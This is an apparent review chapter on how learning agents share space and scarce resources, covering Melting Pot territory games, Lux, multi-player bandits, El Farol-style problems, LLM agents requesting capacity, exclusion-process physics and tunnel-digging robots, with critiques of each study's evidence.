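In the Territory games in Melting Pot, the land is the resource. Agents claim sections of wall by painting them in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then has a 1% chance of giving its owner a reward at each step, so a wall that dries with 500 steps left will yield about five rewards. An agent can paint a wall by touching it or by flinging paint up to two cells, which lets it take the far side of a thick wall from a neighbour.

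Agents can also fire a beam. Two hits permanently destroy a section of wall, while two hits on an agent remove it for the rest of the episode and leave all its walls unclaimed. A successful attack therefore opens up a rival's whole territory permanently, whereas in Gathering the gain is temporary. Early attacks are the most valuable because the captured walls provide reward for longer.

Agapiou and colleagues describe three versions. In Open, nine agents start close together, away from the walls. In Inside Out, five agents start around the edge of a maze that changes every episode, so they have to settle new borders each time as they move inwards. In Rooms, each agent starts in its own room. If they all stay there, they all earn a steady reward. But an agent that breaks into a neighbour's room leaves its own undefended, which gives a third agent a reason to invade. The fighting can spread,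 and any walls it destroys are lost to everyone.

The researchers tested trained agents with unfamiliar ones, some of them very aggressive. They produced the aggressive agents by training them alongside others that earned a bonus for firing, but the aggressive agents never received this bonus. The amount of fighting an agent learns therefore depends on the agents it trains with as well as on the payoffs.

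A single agent had little chance against a group of aggressors. In Inside Out, even agents trained for a test against four aggressors did no better than agents that moved at random. A few of the training methods also produced agents that scored below random in a much easier test in Rooms, where an agent's eight neighbours did nothing and it could have claimed almost everything. These agents may have learned habits that worked with active neighbours and failed to adapt when the neighbours were inactive.

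### Using bodies as a wall

In most of these experiments, agents keep rivals out with a beam or with the help of walls. An agent could also block a narrow entrance just by standing in it, and in the version of the commons game that *Gossip Agents* describes, an apple cannot regrow on a tile where an agent is standing. But the researchers did not compare worlds where agents can share a cell with worlds where they cannot, so we can't tell how much the exclusion rule contributed to the results.

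The rule against sharing a place matters in Lux, a strategy game in which two teams collect fuel and build cities. The team with more city tiles at the end wins. In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained teams of up to hundreds of units to play it. A tile holds only one unit unless it is part of that unit's own team's city. If two units try to enter the same tile outside a city, neither moves. Units cannot enter an enemy city at all.

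As training went on, workers began to stand in diagonal rows and move forwards and backwards together. When one died, another nearby took its place. The rows protected the team's territory and restricted the enemy's movements. The teams also built cities in long rows that served the same purpose.

Chen and colleagues do not explain why the rows are diagonal, but the rules of movement suggest a reason. Units cannot share a tile and move only up, down, left or right, so an enemy cannot pass through a worker or between two workers whose tiles touch at the corners. Ten workers in a diagonal line across a corner of the map close off the 45 tiles behind them, while ten placed along two sides of a square would close off only 25.

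To check that the teams had learned this formation, the researchers counted how often five or more workers stood in a diagonal row during a game. The count generally rose with training. This fits their account, but better teams may also keep more workers alive, and more workers would form more diagonals by chance. It would help to compare the count with that expected from randomly placed workers, and to test whether teams that use the formation more also win more games.

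A single neural network also chose the actions of every unit on the team, so the workers were not independent agents with their own interests. The network observed the whole map, and in the final stage of training its only reward was for winning. A worker that holds its place in a row cannot collect fuel elsewhere. Giving up that fuel makes sense for a team with a single reward, but a worker rewarded only for the fuel it collected itself would have a reason to leave the row and let the others hold it.

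## Parking spaces, radio channels and other resources with room for one or a few

The workers in Lux keep enemies out with their bodies, but an exclusion rule can also apply to agents without bodies. If two devices transmit on the same radio channel at the same time, both messages can be lost. In mathematical models of this problem, agents only choose which place to use. The models leave out movement, so agents cannot obstruct a path or queue behind one another.

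The standard model of these resources is the multi-player bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, one player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. In the multi-player version, several players choose at once, and any who choose the same option get nothing that round. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, trace most of the interest in this model to cognitive radio, in which devices learn which channels to use.

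An agent that transmits on an occupied radio channel fails and also ruins the occupant's transmission. This rule is harsher than hard exclusion on a grid, where an agent that tries to enter an occupied cell fails but the occupant loses nothing.

### Two players and three channels

Suppose two players choose among channels worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 per round. A player that chooses at random gets a channel worth 0.5 on average and has it to itself two-thirds of the time, so it earns 0.33.

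| How the players choose | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One takes the best channel, the other the second-best | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| They take turns on the best two | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Both take the best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose uniformly at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The first arrangement is stable because the player on the second-best channel would get 0 by moving to the best one and 0.1 by moving to the worst. However, one player earns almost twice as much as the other. At the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the best channel 64% of the time and the second-best otherwise. They do slightly worse than if they chose among all three channels with equal probability, because they compete for the same two and never use the third.

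If taking the second-best channel counts as cooperation, the channel game is a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma, because two cooperators both take that channel, collide and get nothing. The corridor is a similar problem, since two agents that both yield are stuck.

Agents that learn independently do not reliably learn to use different channels. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes players that each use the upper confidence bound method, which picks the channel whose value could plausibly be highest given the player's record. They do well on average, but in some runs their regret, the reward lost compared with the best split of channels, keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The method makes no random choices, so two players with matching records will probably keep choosing the same channel.

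### Musical Chairs

Players can avoid collisions by choosing channels at random until each has one to itself. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) presents an algorithm called Musical Chairs based on this idea. The players cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are, but each can tell when it has collided with another.

1. For a fixed number of rounds, each player chooses at random among all the options. It records the average reward of each and counts its collisions.
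2. It uses the collisions to estimate the number of players, N.
3. It chooses at random among the N options that look best until it picks one without a collision.
4. It stays on that option for the rest of the game, even if others collide with it later.

The estimate in step 2 works because collisions become more common as players are added. With K options, a player avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), which is 2/3 in the example above. With ten options, a player collides in about 34% of rounds if there are five players, 41% if there are six and 47% if there are seven. A few thousand rounds are enough to tell these cases apart.

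In step 3, two players choosing between two channels lose one round on average before both settle, like the coin-tossing agents in the corridor. Each player is equally likely to end up with the better channel. With three players, two may settle first. The third then has a one-in-three chance per round of finding the free channel, and each time it fails, one of the settled players also loses its reward for that round. The settled player still keeps its channel, so the first player to settle on a channel effectively owns it.

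Rosenski and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret stays below a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Most of the regret comes from learning. Six players can lose up to 18,000 units of reward during 3,000 rounds of learning, but they lose at most about 530 on average while settling. In simulations with six players and ten options, the players stopped losing reward once they had settled. Under an earlier algorithm, MEGA, they never completely stopped colliding.

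Staying on one channel is a disadvantage when players come and go, because a good channel can remain empty after its occupant leaves. A newcomer may not know that the channel is good, since every attempt to use it while it was occupied ended in a collision. Rosenski and colleagues therefore have all players start again at regular intervals. In one test with players joining and leaving, this method did worse than MEGA over 500,000 rounds but better over 6 million.

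There is less evidence from real networks. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes a trial in the French city of Rennes in which a device learned to choose among three channels. After 129 transmissions, its transmission rate was twice that of devices that chose at random. A device can therefore learn quickly which channels work well, but the trial does not show that many learning devices would settle on different channels.

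### A player that wants the best channel

Musical Chairs assumes that everyone follows the procedure. A selfish player could instead choose the best channel in every round of step 3. The other player would keep colliding until it happened to pick the second-best channel, and would then stay there. The selfish player would then earn 0.9 per round instead of having an even chance of earning 0.9 or 0.5. If both players did this, they would collide forever.

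Boursier and Perchet (2020) prove in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* that players cannot always stop a selfish player from taking the best channel. Suppose players observe only their own rewards, so a zero could mean either a collision or a useless channel. If a selfish player never leaves the best channel, the others get zero whenever they try it, exactly as they would if the channel were worthless and there were one player fewer. An efficient method has to abandon a worthless channel, so it also abandons this one to the selfish player. The theorem allows for any selfish strategy, including one that knows the channels' values in advance. Whether a robust method exists against more realistic selfish players is an open question.

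If players can observe a channel's quality even when they collide, taking turns solves the problem. In the two-player example, each would use the best channel every other round and earn 0.7 on average. A selfish player that stayed on the best channel would collide half the time and earn only 0.45. Its partner would earn even less, 0.25, but the selfish player would gain nothing from this harm. Boursier and Perchet prove that under their version of this method, a player can gain only a little by deviating, and the gain per round becomes negligible in a long game. However, their players are programmed to rotate, and the independent Q-learners in Papadopoulos and colleagues' races did not reliably learn to take turns.

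Players that can observe collisions can use them to send messages. At an agreed time, a deliberate collision means 1 and no collision means 0. This lets players share what they have learned and do nearly as well as they would under central control. A selfish player can corrupt a message only by adding collisions, which can change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0. The receiver therefore repeats the message back so that the sender can check whether it has changed.

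If it has, all the players punish one another for the rest of the game, because they don't know who interfered. They choose the better channels more often, so that a selfish player cannot do well anywhere. With the values above, a punisher would choose the best channel at least 48% of the time and the second-best at least 7%. The selfish player would then earn at most 0.47 instead of 0.7. The proof shows that a player gains nothing by deviating if the others carry out the punishment, but not that they would want to, since punishing also lowers their own rewards. An owner who threatens to fight for its property has the same problem.

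Sometimes a clash only reduces the reward. *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies players that split an option's reward when they choose the same one. If both players in the example took the best channel, each would get 0.45, so one would still prefer the second-best channel, worth 0.5. But if the second-best channel were worth only 0.4, both would stay on the best one and earn 0.9 in total, instead of the 1.3 they would earn by using separate channels. A softer penalty removes the risk of getting nothing, but it gives selfish players less reason to spread out.

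### Cars that choose their own parking space

In parking, cars have to reach a space as well as choose one. In *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, Tanner (2024) trained up to seven cars in a simulated car park with 36 spaces. Each car learned independently, with a large reward for parking, a large penalty for crashing and a small penalty for every step. In most experiments, parked cars filled 16 of the spaces, leaving 20 for at most seven learners, so there was little scarcity.

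At first, each car had its own assigned space. Pairs of cars parked successfully in 99.3% of attempts, and groups of seven in 97.4%. A car that trained alone succeeded only 30.9% of the time, because it tended to learn to stop rather than risk a crash. Tanner suggests that other moving cars helped by providing more practice at avoiding collisions. In a separate comparison, letting seven cars see one another's assigned spaces raised their success rate from 95.2% to 98.1%. When cars could choose their own spaces, the success rate was 99.9% for one car and 99.5% for seven.

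In these later experiments, a car could declare a space as its goal, change its goal or declare none. When Tanner increased the penalty for changing goals, cars more often drove towards a space without declaring it, and declared a goal only when they were unlikely to lose it. Tanner calls this selfish because it hid their destinations from other cars.

Tanner also tested whether cars would give way to a car closer to the space they wanted. They learned to do so only when they faced a penalty for keeping a space as their goal while another car was closer to it. The abstract reports "a form of collaboration that cannot arise without competition", apparently because giving way and undeclared driving increased together under the broadest version of this penalty.

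The penalty could have caused both changes, since it applied only to a car that kept its declared goal. The changes therefore do not show that the cars needed to compete in order to collaborate. A car could avoid the penalty by withdrawing its declaration and still driving to the same space. Tanner's measure would count this as giving way, because it records only whether the goal changed. Cars also seemed to give way to others they could not observe, which Tanner does not explain. A general tendency to avoid declaring goals would produce this result too. A better test would record whether the cars actually left the space to the closer car.

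### Room for more than one

When a resource has room for several users, the right number need to turn up, but they don't each need a different place. The classic example is the El Farol Bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the original version, as described in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if attendance stays within a limit. If they all reason alike, they all go or all stay at home.

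The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem has as many restaurants as customers, and each restaurant can serve one customer. Everyone could be served if they all chose different restaurants, whereas the bar has to leave some people out whenever more want to come than it can hold. In Polenakis and colleagues' version, customers who choose the same restaurant all go unserved. This version is a multi-player bandit with equally good options. If many customers choose at random, about 37% get served, and learning can raise this to between 50% and 80%.

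Capacity also changes how well random choice works. Suppose each agent decides independently whether to go:

| Agents | Capacity | Chance that each agent goes | Chance of exceeding capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% | 2% |

If average attendance equals capacity, the larger bar is too full almost half the time, though usually by only a few people. If agents go slightly less often, it is almost never too full, while agents still often clash over a place for one. Agents sharing a resource with room for many can therefore rely on a small safety margin instead of agreeing on who goes.

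In the minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, an odd number of agents each choose one of two options, and those who pick the less popular one win. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, had 101 Q-learners play it. Each agent observed how many had gone to the bar in the previous round and received a reward of 1 for being in the minority. The best possible result is a split of 50 and 51. If each agent chose by tossing a coin, attendance would typically be about five away from an even split.

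The outcome depended on how much the agents explored. With almost no exploration, they did about as badly as if they had tossed coins. An early win could fix an agent's choice, and the group fell into repeating patterns far from an even split. With moderate exploration, the agents escaped these patterns and settled into a split of 50 and 51 every round. With more exploration, they did worse than if they had tossed coins, and with still more, their choices became essentially random.

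Zheng and colleagues attribute the best outcome to agents developing different preferences. For example, 50 agents could always go, 50 could always stay away and one could switch. Those who always go win when the switcher stays away, and those who always stay away win when it goes. The switcher is always in the majority, so it never wins. This would not show up in the researchers' measure of success, which is only how far attendance is from an even split.

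### Language models competing for capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided independently whether to request a unit from a system that could supply one or two. They had information about the capacity and recent demand but could not communicate. Some prompts also gave an agent a temperament, such as cautious or optimistic.

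In tests of models from 2025 or earlier, with four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents that each requested access at random half the time would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson note that the runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap between larger and smaller models.

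The rewards help explain why both groups did worse than random. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, which depended on how many of the other three made a request:

| Others that request | Payoff for requesting | Payoff for not requesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |

When exactly two others make a request, an agent loses whether or not it makes one too, so it has no reason to hold back even though its request would cause an overload. If all four agents play the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each makes a request about 65% of the time and the system is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this overload rate. The random baseline is a good target for someone running the system, but these payoffs don't encourage agents to match it.

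The prompts had a larger effect than model size. In runs with three agents and one unit, the overload rate ranged from 25% when all the agents had cautious prompts to 89% when all had optimistic ones. Mori and Johnson suggest that models overload the system because they reason alike and make the same choices at the same time. But in these runs, the agents' choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated. Three agents that each made a request 80% of the time, independently of one another, would cause an overload in about 90% of rounds. The optimistic agents may simply have made too many requests.

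Mori and Johnson also describe "tribes" of aggressive, conservative and opportunistic agents. These are statistical clusters of agents with similar behaviour, not groups whose members recognised or supported one another. Opportunistic agents, almost half the total, made requests in 85% of rounds but rarely succeeded. Conservative agents made requests in 20% of rounds, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Temperament prompts account for some of these differences, since 58% of the agents told to be cautious fell into the conservative cluster.

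## What crowding does to agents that are all learning

In the channel and bar problems, agents only choose a place. When hundreds of agents also have to move through a shared space, each one affects what all the others experience and learn. But a crowd can also jam without any learning. Physicists' models show which jams arise this way, because the particles in them cannot occupy the same place and follow fixed rules.

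### Jams without learning

*Some Exact Results for the Exclusion Process* (Mallick, 2011) describes particles on a ring of sites, each of which holds at most one particle. In the one-way version, every particle tries to hop to the next site at random moments and succeeds if that site is empty. In the long run, all arrangements of the particles are equally likely. On a large ring with density ρ, the site ahead of a particle is therefore empty with probability 1 − ρ, and the flow past any point is ρ(1 − ρ). At a density of 0.5, particles move at half their free speed and the flow reaches its maximum of 0.25. At a density of 0.9, the flow is 0.09, the same as at 0.1.

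The exclusion rule alone causes this slowdown, but traffic never stops while there are empty sites. Lasting jams appear when particles can meet head-on. In *Jamming and Attraction of Interacting Run-and-Tumble Random Walkers* (2016), two particles that collide on a ring both stand still until one happens to reverse, which is the same deadlock as in the corridor, even though the particles have no rewards or policies.

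With many particles, such a pair starts a larger jam. Soto and Golestanian (2013), in *Run-and-tumble in a crowded environment*, simulated particles that keep moving in one direction and, with probability α per step, pick a new direction at random. If α is zero, moving particles run into the back of existing clusters until all are stuck, whatever the density. The exception is a ring on which all the particles happen to face the same way. If α is above zero, particles at the edge of a cluster sometimes turn round and leave, so clusters and moving particles coexist.

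A formula that Soto and Golestanian fitted to their one-dimensional simulations gives the share of particles that can move at any moment:

| Chance of picking a new direction per step | Free to move at density 0.2 | Free to move at density 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a density of 0.2, four-fifths of the ring is empty, yet nearly all the particles are stuck if they rarely change direction. When particles turn a tenth as often, they stay stuck about 50 times longer. An agent that has learned to always head for its goal also rarely changes direction, so well-trained agents with opposing goals could jam more than beginners that move at random.

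Jams also form on open grids. In *Jamming and flocking in the restricted active Potts model* (2022), Karmakar, Chatterjee and colleagues simulated particles on a 100 × 100 grid, each with a preferred direction (up, down, left or right) that changed at random. With one particle per cell and strongly directed movement, the particles gathered into a dense diagonal band. The preferred directions were left or down on one edge of the band and right or up on the other, so the particles held each other in place. The jams loosened when a cell could hold more particles or when the repulsion was softer. Part of this loosening may have occurred because particles in the same cell tended to align their directions.

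Given these bands, another check on the diagonal rows of workers in Lux would be to count how many diagonals form when untrained units move towards fixed targets.

Orderly traffic doesn't require learning. In *Jamming transition in a driven lattice gas* (2014), particles travel in opposite directions on two parallel lanes. When two meet, they swap places or, if there is room, one changes lane. Depending on the rates of these moves, either each direction ends up with its own lane or the particles form a solid cluster, with half facing each way. An observer might mistake the separate lanes for a learned convention, such as keeping to the right.

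The word "jam" can mislead readers who compare these models. *Critical dynamics of the jamming transition in one-dimensional nonequilibrium lattice-gas models* (2015) notes that the basic one-way process has no jamming transition, but that one can occur if the chance of hopping follows a different rule. In this literature, a jam is a long gap in front of one particle with others bunched up behind it, and it occurs at low density.

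Jain and Chatterjee (2026), in *Jamming transition in an active exclusion process*, studied a version in which particles hop more slowly when the gap ahead is long. Making the particles more persistent prevented the long gap from forming, so by this definition there was no jam. But it also reduced how often particles could move, and particles that never reversed stopped completely, which most people would call a jam.

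### Two hundred learners on a ring

In *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025) gave each particle its own neural network. They placed 200 of these agents on a ring and set the density by changing the number of sites, from 20,000 for a density of 0.01 to 334 for 0.6.

Each agent observes the 21 sites centred on its own position, and its network outputs the probability that the agent moves right rather than left. The agent earns 1 for entering an empty site and loses 100 for entering an occupied one. Each agent makes about 50 moves per episode, at random times. After the episode, every network is updated from its own agent's experience. The discount factor is 0.9, and the longest runs lasted 5 million episodes.

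Unlike in most of the worlds described so far, exclusion here is soft, so an agent can move onto an occupied site but is penalised for it. Agents also cannot wait, so one with a neighbour on each side has to enter an occupied site either way. If agents were placed at random, one per site, this would happen to 1% of them at a density of 0.1, 9% at 0.3 and 25% at 0.5.

At low densities, all the agents moved in the same direction at similar speeds after about 10,000 episodes, and their average reward rose steadily to its best level. Above a density of 0.3, the agents split into two groups that moved in opposite directions and passed through each other. The groups began to form after about 30,000 episodes, around the time the average reward stopped rising and started to fall. The fall was so small compared with the earlier rise that Bektas and colleagues had to enlarge that part of the curve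 to show it.

The split was more even than chance would produce. If 200 agents each picked a direction by tossing a coin, the number going right would typically differ from 100 by about seven. Bektas and colleagues found significantly less variation than that across repeated runs. The agents fell into four types, two for each direction, based on how their networks responded to an extra neighbour. The researchers could not find a simple rule that separated the two types travelling the same way.

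The agents mostly learned to keep their distance from each other. They shared a site less often than randomly placed agents would, and tended to leave the sites next to them empty. So at high density, each agent learned something sensible about its neighbours, but together they settled into a pattern that earned less reward than an earlier one.

### Why the two streams form

Bektas and colleagues explain the split by how long encounters last. Two agents that travel side by side at nearly the same speed stay close together, so if they collide once, they are likely to collide again. Agents that travel in opposite directions separate quickly. Each agent therefore learns to move differently from its neighbours, which shortens each encounter. But an agent that travels against a stream meets many more neighbours. On a ring of 400 sites with 100 agents going each way, an agent that moves one site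 per step passes a new opponent about every two steps.

In support of this, they found that collisions persisted for less time as training went on. They also derived a formula in which an agent's expected discounted reward rises as collisions become less bunched. The formula is less convincing, because an agent that collides on one move in ten averages −9.1 per move whether its collisions come singly or in runs, so bunching doesn't change the expected discounted reward in a steady state. The derivation gets a different answer because it treats the persistence of collisions and the persistence of collision-free moves as separate quantities, when they have to be equal if there are only two possible rewards.

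A weaker version of the account could still be right, in which an agent already in an encounter gains by ending it quickly because later collisions count for less. Varying the discount factor could test this. If agents that learn only from the reward for their next move still split into two streams, the length of encounters cannot be the reason.

To check whether the split could arise from simple forces, Bektas and colleagues built a model without neural networks or learning. An agent's velocity v changes at the rate

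v − v³ + s ρ sign(v − u)/(v − u)² − r × (slope of ρ) + noise

Here ρ is the density around the agent, u is the average velocity of the agents nearby, and s and r are constants. The first two terms drive the agent towards a speed of 1 in either direction. The term with s pushes the agent's velocity away from that of its neighbours, and the term with r pushes the agent away from crowded spots. With s = 1.17, the value they used, a velocity difference of 1 produces a push of 0.12 at a density of 0.1 and 0.59 at a density of 0.5.

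This model reproduced the change, although its rules were the same at every density. Its agents moved together at low density and split into two evenly balanced streams at high density. In both the model and the learning agents, velocities took much longer to change near a density of 0.3, which is typical of a phase transition such as the one between a liquid and a gas. The result shows that a push away from the neighbours' velocity is enough to produce two streams, but not that the networks learned such a push, since Bektas and colleagues built it into the model based on their own explanation.

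The two streams probably depend on soft exclusion. Under hard exclusion, agents on a single ring could not pass through each other, so two opposing groups with fixed directions would come to a standstill, as Soto and Golestanian's particles did. Bektas and colleagues suggest that their transition may be related to jamming, because it occurs at about the density where the agents' zones of repulsion fill the ring. But their agents never stop moving, and crowding leads to collision penalties instead of lost time.

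### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Bektas and colleagues compare the outcome to the tragedy of the commons, because each agent improves its own reward without being able to foresee the effect on the group. Agents do reduce one another's rewards here. When one enters an occupied site, only the entering agent receives the penalty of 100, so an agent has no direct reason to keep out of places that others will need to enter.

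*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) models learning agents on shared patches of land, where each agent on a patch with n occupants bears a crowding cost of c × n. An agent's presence also adds c to the cost of each of the other n − 1 agents, and a toll of c × (n − 1) would charge it for this harm. With five agents on a patch and c = 1, each agent bears a cost of 5 and imposes a total of 4 on the others, so the toll would have almost the same effect as doubling the crowding cost.

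However, harm to others is not enough to make the ring a commons. Individuals must also gain by doing what harms the group, and nobody has shown that they do. If 199 agents all moved right, a single agent that turned left would meet every one of them, so it seems unlikely to gain by turning. If it doesn't gain, the split is a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma. A researcher could find out by placing one left-moving agent in a crowd trained to move right and measuring its reward. Another test, as with deadlock in a corridor, would be to give every agent the group's average reward. The agents also use nothing up, so the harm comes from interference rather than the depletion seen in the apple games.

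### Crowded grids with a single goal

The ring has one dimension and no destination. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents on square grids that all have to reach the same goal. An agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. It loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 on reaching the goal. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 runs of each and up to 1,500 training episodes per run. The number of agents ranged from 2 to 288:

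| Grid | Density 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 16 × 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 24 × 24 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| 32 × 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Not tested |

Two measures summarise each combination. The success rate is the fraction of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index is based on the bracketed term in the Q-learning formula, which is the gap between new evidence and the old estimate. Yamaguchi computes how much this gap varies within an episode, divides by the highest value found in any combination, and subtracts the result from 1. An index close to 1 means learning is stable.

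Yamaguchi describes three regimes. On small, sparse grids, agents succeed together and learning is stable. In a fragile zone between order and failure, success comes and goes during training. For example, with 18 agents on the 24 × 24 grid, arrival times repeatedly drew together and then spread apart. On larger or denser grids, success falls to almost zero, a regime Yamaguchi calls jammed or disordered.

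The proposed cause of the fragile zone is "kernel drift", the non-stationarity that independent learners face because the others are learning too.

Some of the pattern would appear even if agents never got in each other's way, because an episode succeeds only if every agent arrives. If each agent arrived 99% of the time, independently of the others, a pair would succeed in 98% of episodes, a group of 32 in 72%, and a group of 288 in only 6%. The rule for ending an episode may lower the success rate of large groups further. Training episodes end once the group's total reward reaches 0.8 times the number of agents. Two agents can reach that total only if both arrive, but 100 agents could reach it with ten still on their way. If test episodes end by the same rule, many large groups would count as failures because the episode stopped too early.

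The boundaries between the regimes are also partly a matter of definition. Yamaguchi sets the threshold for each measure at its 60th percentile, so about two-fifths of the combinations will lie above it whatever the agents do. The paper is also inconsistent about stability. The main text describes the jammed regime as having low stability, but the appendix reports that the learning gap varied little on large grids, especially in the jammed cases, which would make the stability index high. Agents that never reach the goal lose a predictable 0.005 at every step, so a high index may just reflect their failure to reach it.

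Yamaguchi calls the method fully independent learning, but all the agents share one neural network and one store of experience. Each agent acts separately, and the network receives its identifying number as an input, but every agent's experience changes the policy of all the others. The store holds 100,000 steps, which is at least 780 episodes for two agents on the smallest grid but fewer than two full-length episodes for 288 agents. Experience therefore becomes outdated and disappears at different rates across the map of regimes, which could affect learning as much as density does.

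In a further test, Yamaguchi removed the identifying numbers and ran each combination 25 times on the two smaller grids. Success no longer varied with density, and none of the three regimes appeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift, which disappears without them.

That conclusion goes too far. Without the numbers, all the agents face the same kind of environment, but that environment still changes whenever their shared policy does. Crowding can hardly explain why two agents on 64 cells lost the coordination they had shown with the numbers, since they would seldom meet and a single policy of heading for the goal would work for both. The updates to the network also became several times larger without the numbers, which suggests that removing them disrupted learning more generally.

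Yamaguchi writes of congestion and jamming but does not say what happens when an agent tries to enter an occupied cell, so it is also unclear whether the agents physically exclude one another. Since all the agents have the same goal cell, they must either share it or stop taking up space when they arrive. If they can share the other cells as well, no jam can form. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this training method fails as groups and grids grow, but not that the failure comes from agents blocking one another.

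### Robots that learn when to stay out of a tunnel

Physical robots block one another without being programmed to. In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (Aina, Avinery and colleagues, 2022), a small group of robots dug in a tunnel only 1.5 body lengths wide, modelled on fire ant nests. Each robot drove to the end of the tunnel, picked up magnetic pellets and carried them out. After every 300 grams delivered, the researchers moved the remaining pellets back one body length, so the tunnel grew from one body length to about ten. The robots could not communicate, but their touch sensors could detect when they had hit another robot rather than a wall.

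The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the "active" rules, robots always entered the tunnel and never turned back without pellets. Under the "reversal" rules, they always entered but turned back after 80% of collisions with another robot. Under the "adaptive" rules, the probabilities of entering and of turning back changed as the robots worked.

An adaptive robot estimates the tunnel's length L from the turning of its wheels each time it reaches the pellets. To reduce errors, it moves its old estimate 90% of the way towards the new measurement. With L in body lengths, its probability of turning back after a collision is 0.6/√L. Its probability of entering the tunnel, P, starts at 1 and changes after each trip:

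- After a successful trip, P rises by η × ((L − 1)/L)².
- After an unsuccessful trip, P falls by the same amount.
- After a rest, P rises by a small fixed amount, so that no robot rests forever.

The constant η sets the speed of learning. A robot that decides not to enter goes to a resting area for a minute and then decides again. As the tunnel grows, the robots turn back less readily and adjust P faster:

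| Tunnel length | Chance of turning back after a collision | Change in P after a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.25η |
| 5 | 27% | 0.64η |
| 10 | 19% | 0.81η |

A robot that gives up deep inside a long tunnel wastes a long trip, so it is better for it to try to get past the other robot. A long tunnel also takes longer to clear once several robots are stuck in it, so it is better to have fewer inside to begin with.

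Each version ran three times, for three hours each time. All three dug at about the same rate while the tunnel was short. As it grew, the reversal robots began to outperform the active ones, and the adaptive robots delivered the most pellets in every trial. Robots spent more than 15% of the time in contact with one another inside the tunnel in the active and reversal versions, and about 5% in the adaptive one. Turning back therefore improved digging without much reducing average contact, which fell substantially only when some robots also stayed out of the tunnel.

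The adaptive robots shared the work less equally than the reversal robots. The Gini coefficient for trips, which is 0 when every robot makes the same number, was about 0.3 for the adaptive robots and about 0.06 for the reversal robots. In a group of three, 0.3 could mean that one robot made 60% of the trips and the others made 25% and 15%. Aina and colleagues cite about 0.6 for real ants. They attribute the difference to the larger number of ants, since a tunnel has room for only a few workers at a time however many there are.

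All the robots began with the same rule and probabilities, so the inequality must have come from their different experiences. A robot that succeeds becomes more likely to enter again, while one that fails becomes more likely to rest, which leaves the tunnel clearer for the successful robot and makes its next success more likely. Early luck thus leads to lasting roles, much as it seems to have done for Reddi and Vinnicombe's two agents.

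This is the best evidence here that learning can relieve crowding under real physical exclusion. Unlike most traffic methods for large fleets, the method needs no central controller. But the robots learned only their entry probability, which they adjusted through success and failure. The researchers derived the formula for turning back from simulations and built it in. The adaptive version also changed both behaviours at once, so three trials of each version cannot show how much each behaviour contributed. In preliminary tests, adjusting the entry probability by a fixed amount beat the reversal version in tunnels of about ten body lengths but not in those shorter than four, which suggests that staying out matters mainly when the tunnel is long.

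The robots also had no choice about resting after repeated failures, because the rule automatically lowered their probability of entering. An agent trained to maximise its own deliveries would receive no reward while it rested, so it might learn to keep entering.

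## Experiments that change or remove the exclusion rule

Most of the experiments so far used one exclusion rule throughout, so they cannot show which behaviours the rule caused. In a simulation, a researcher can switch the rule off and see which behaviours disappear.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test keeps the task, rewards and learning method the same and changes only whether agents can overlap. If behaviour differs between the two versions by more than it varies between repeated runs, the exclusion rule is the cause. For example, agents that can pass through each other in a one-lane corridor have no reason to yield, so any waiting that remains must have another cause.

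It also helps to test agents under the rule they were not trained with. Suppose agents trained with the exclusion rule take 30 steps to reach their goals, and agents trained without it take 20. If the first group takes 24 steps when the rule is removed, then six of the ten extra steps came from other agents being in the way. The other four came from detours that the agents had learned and kept making.

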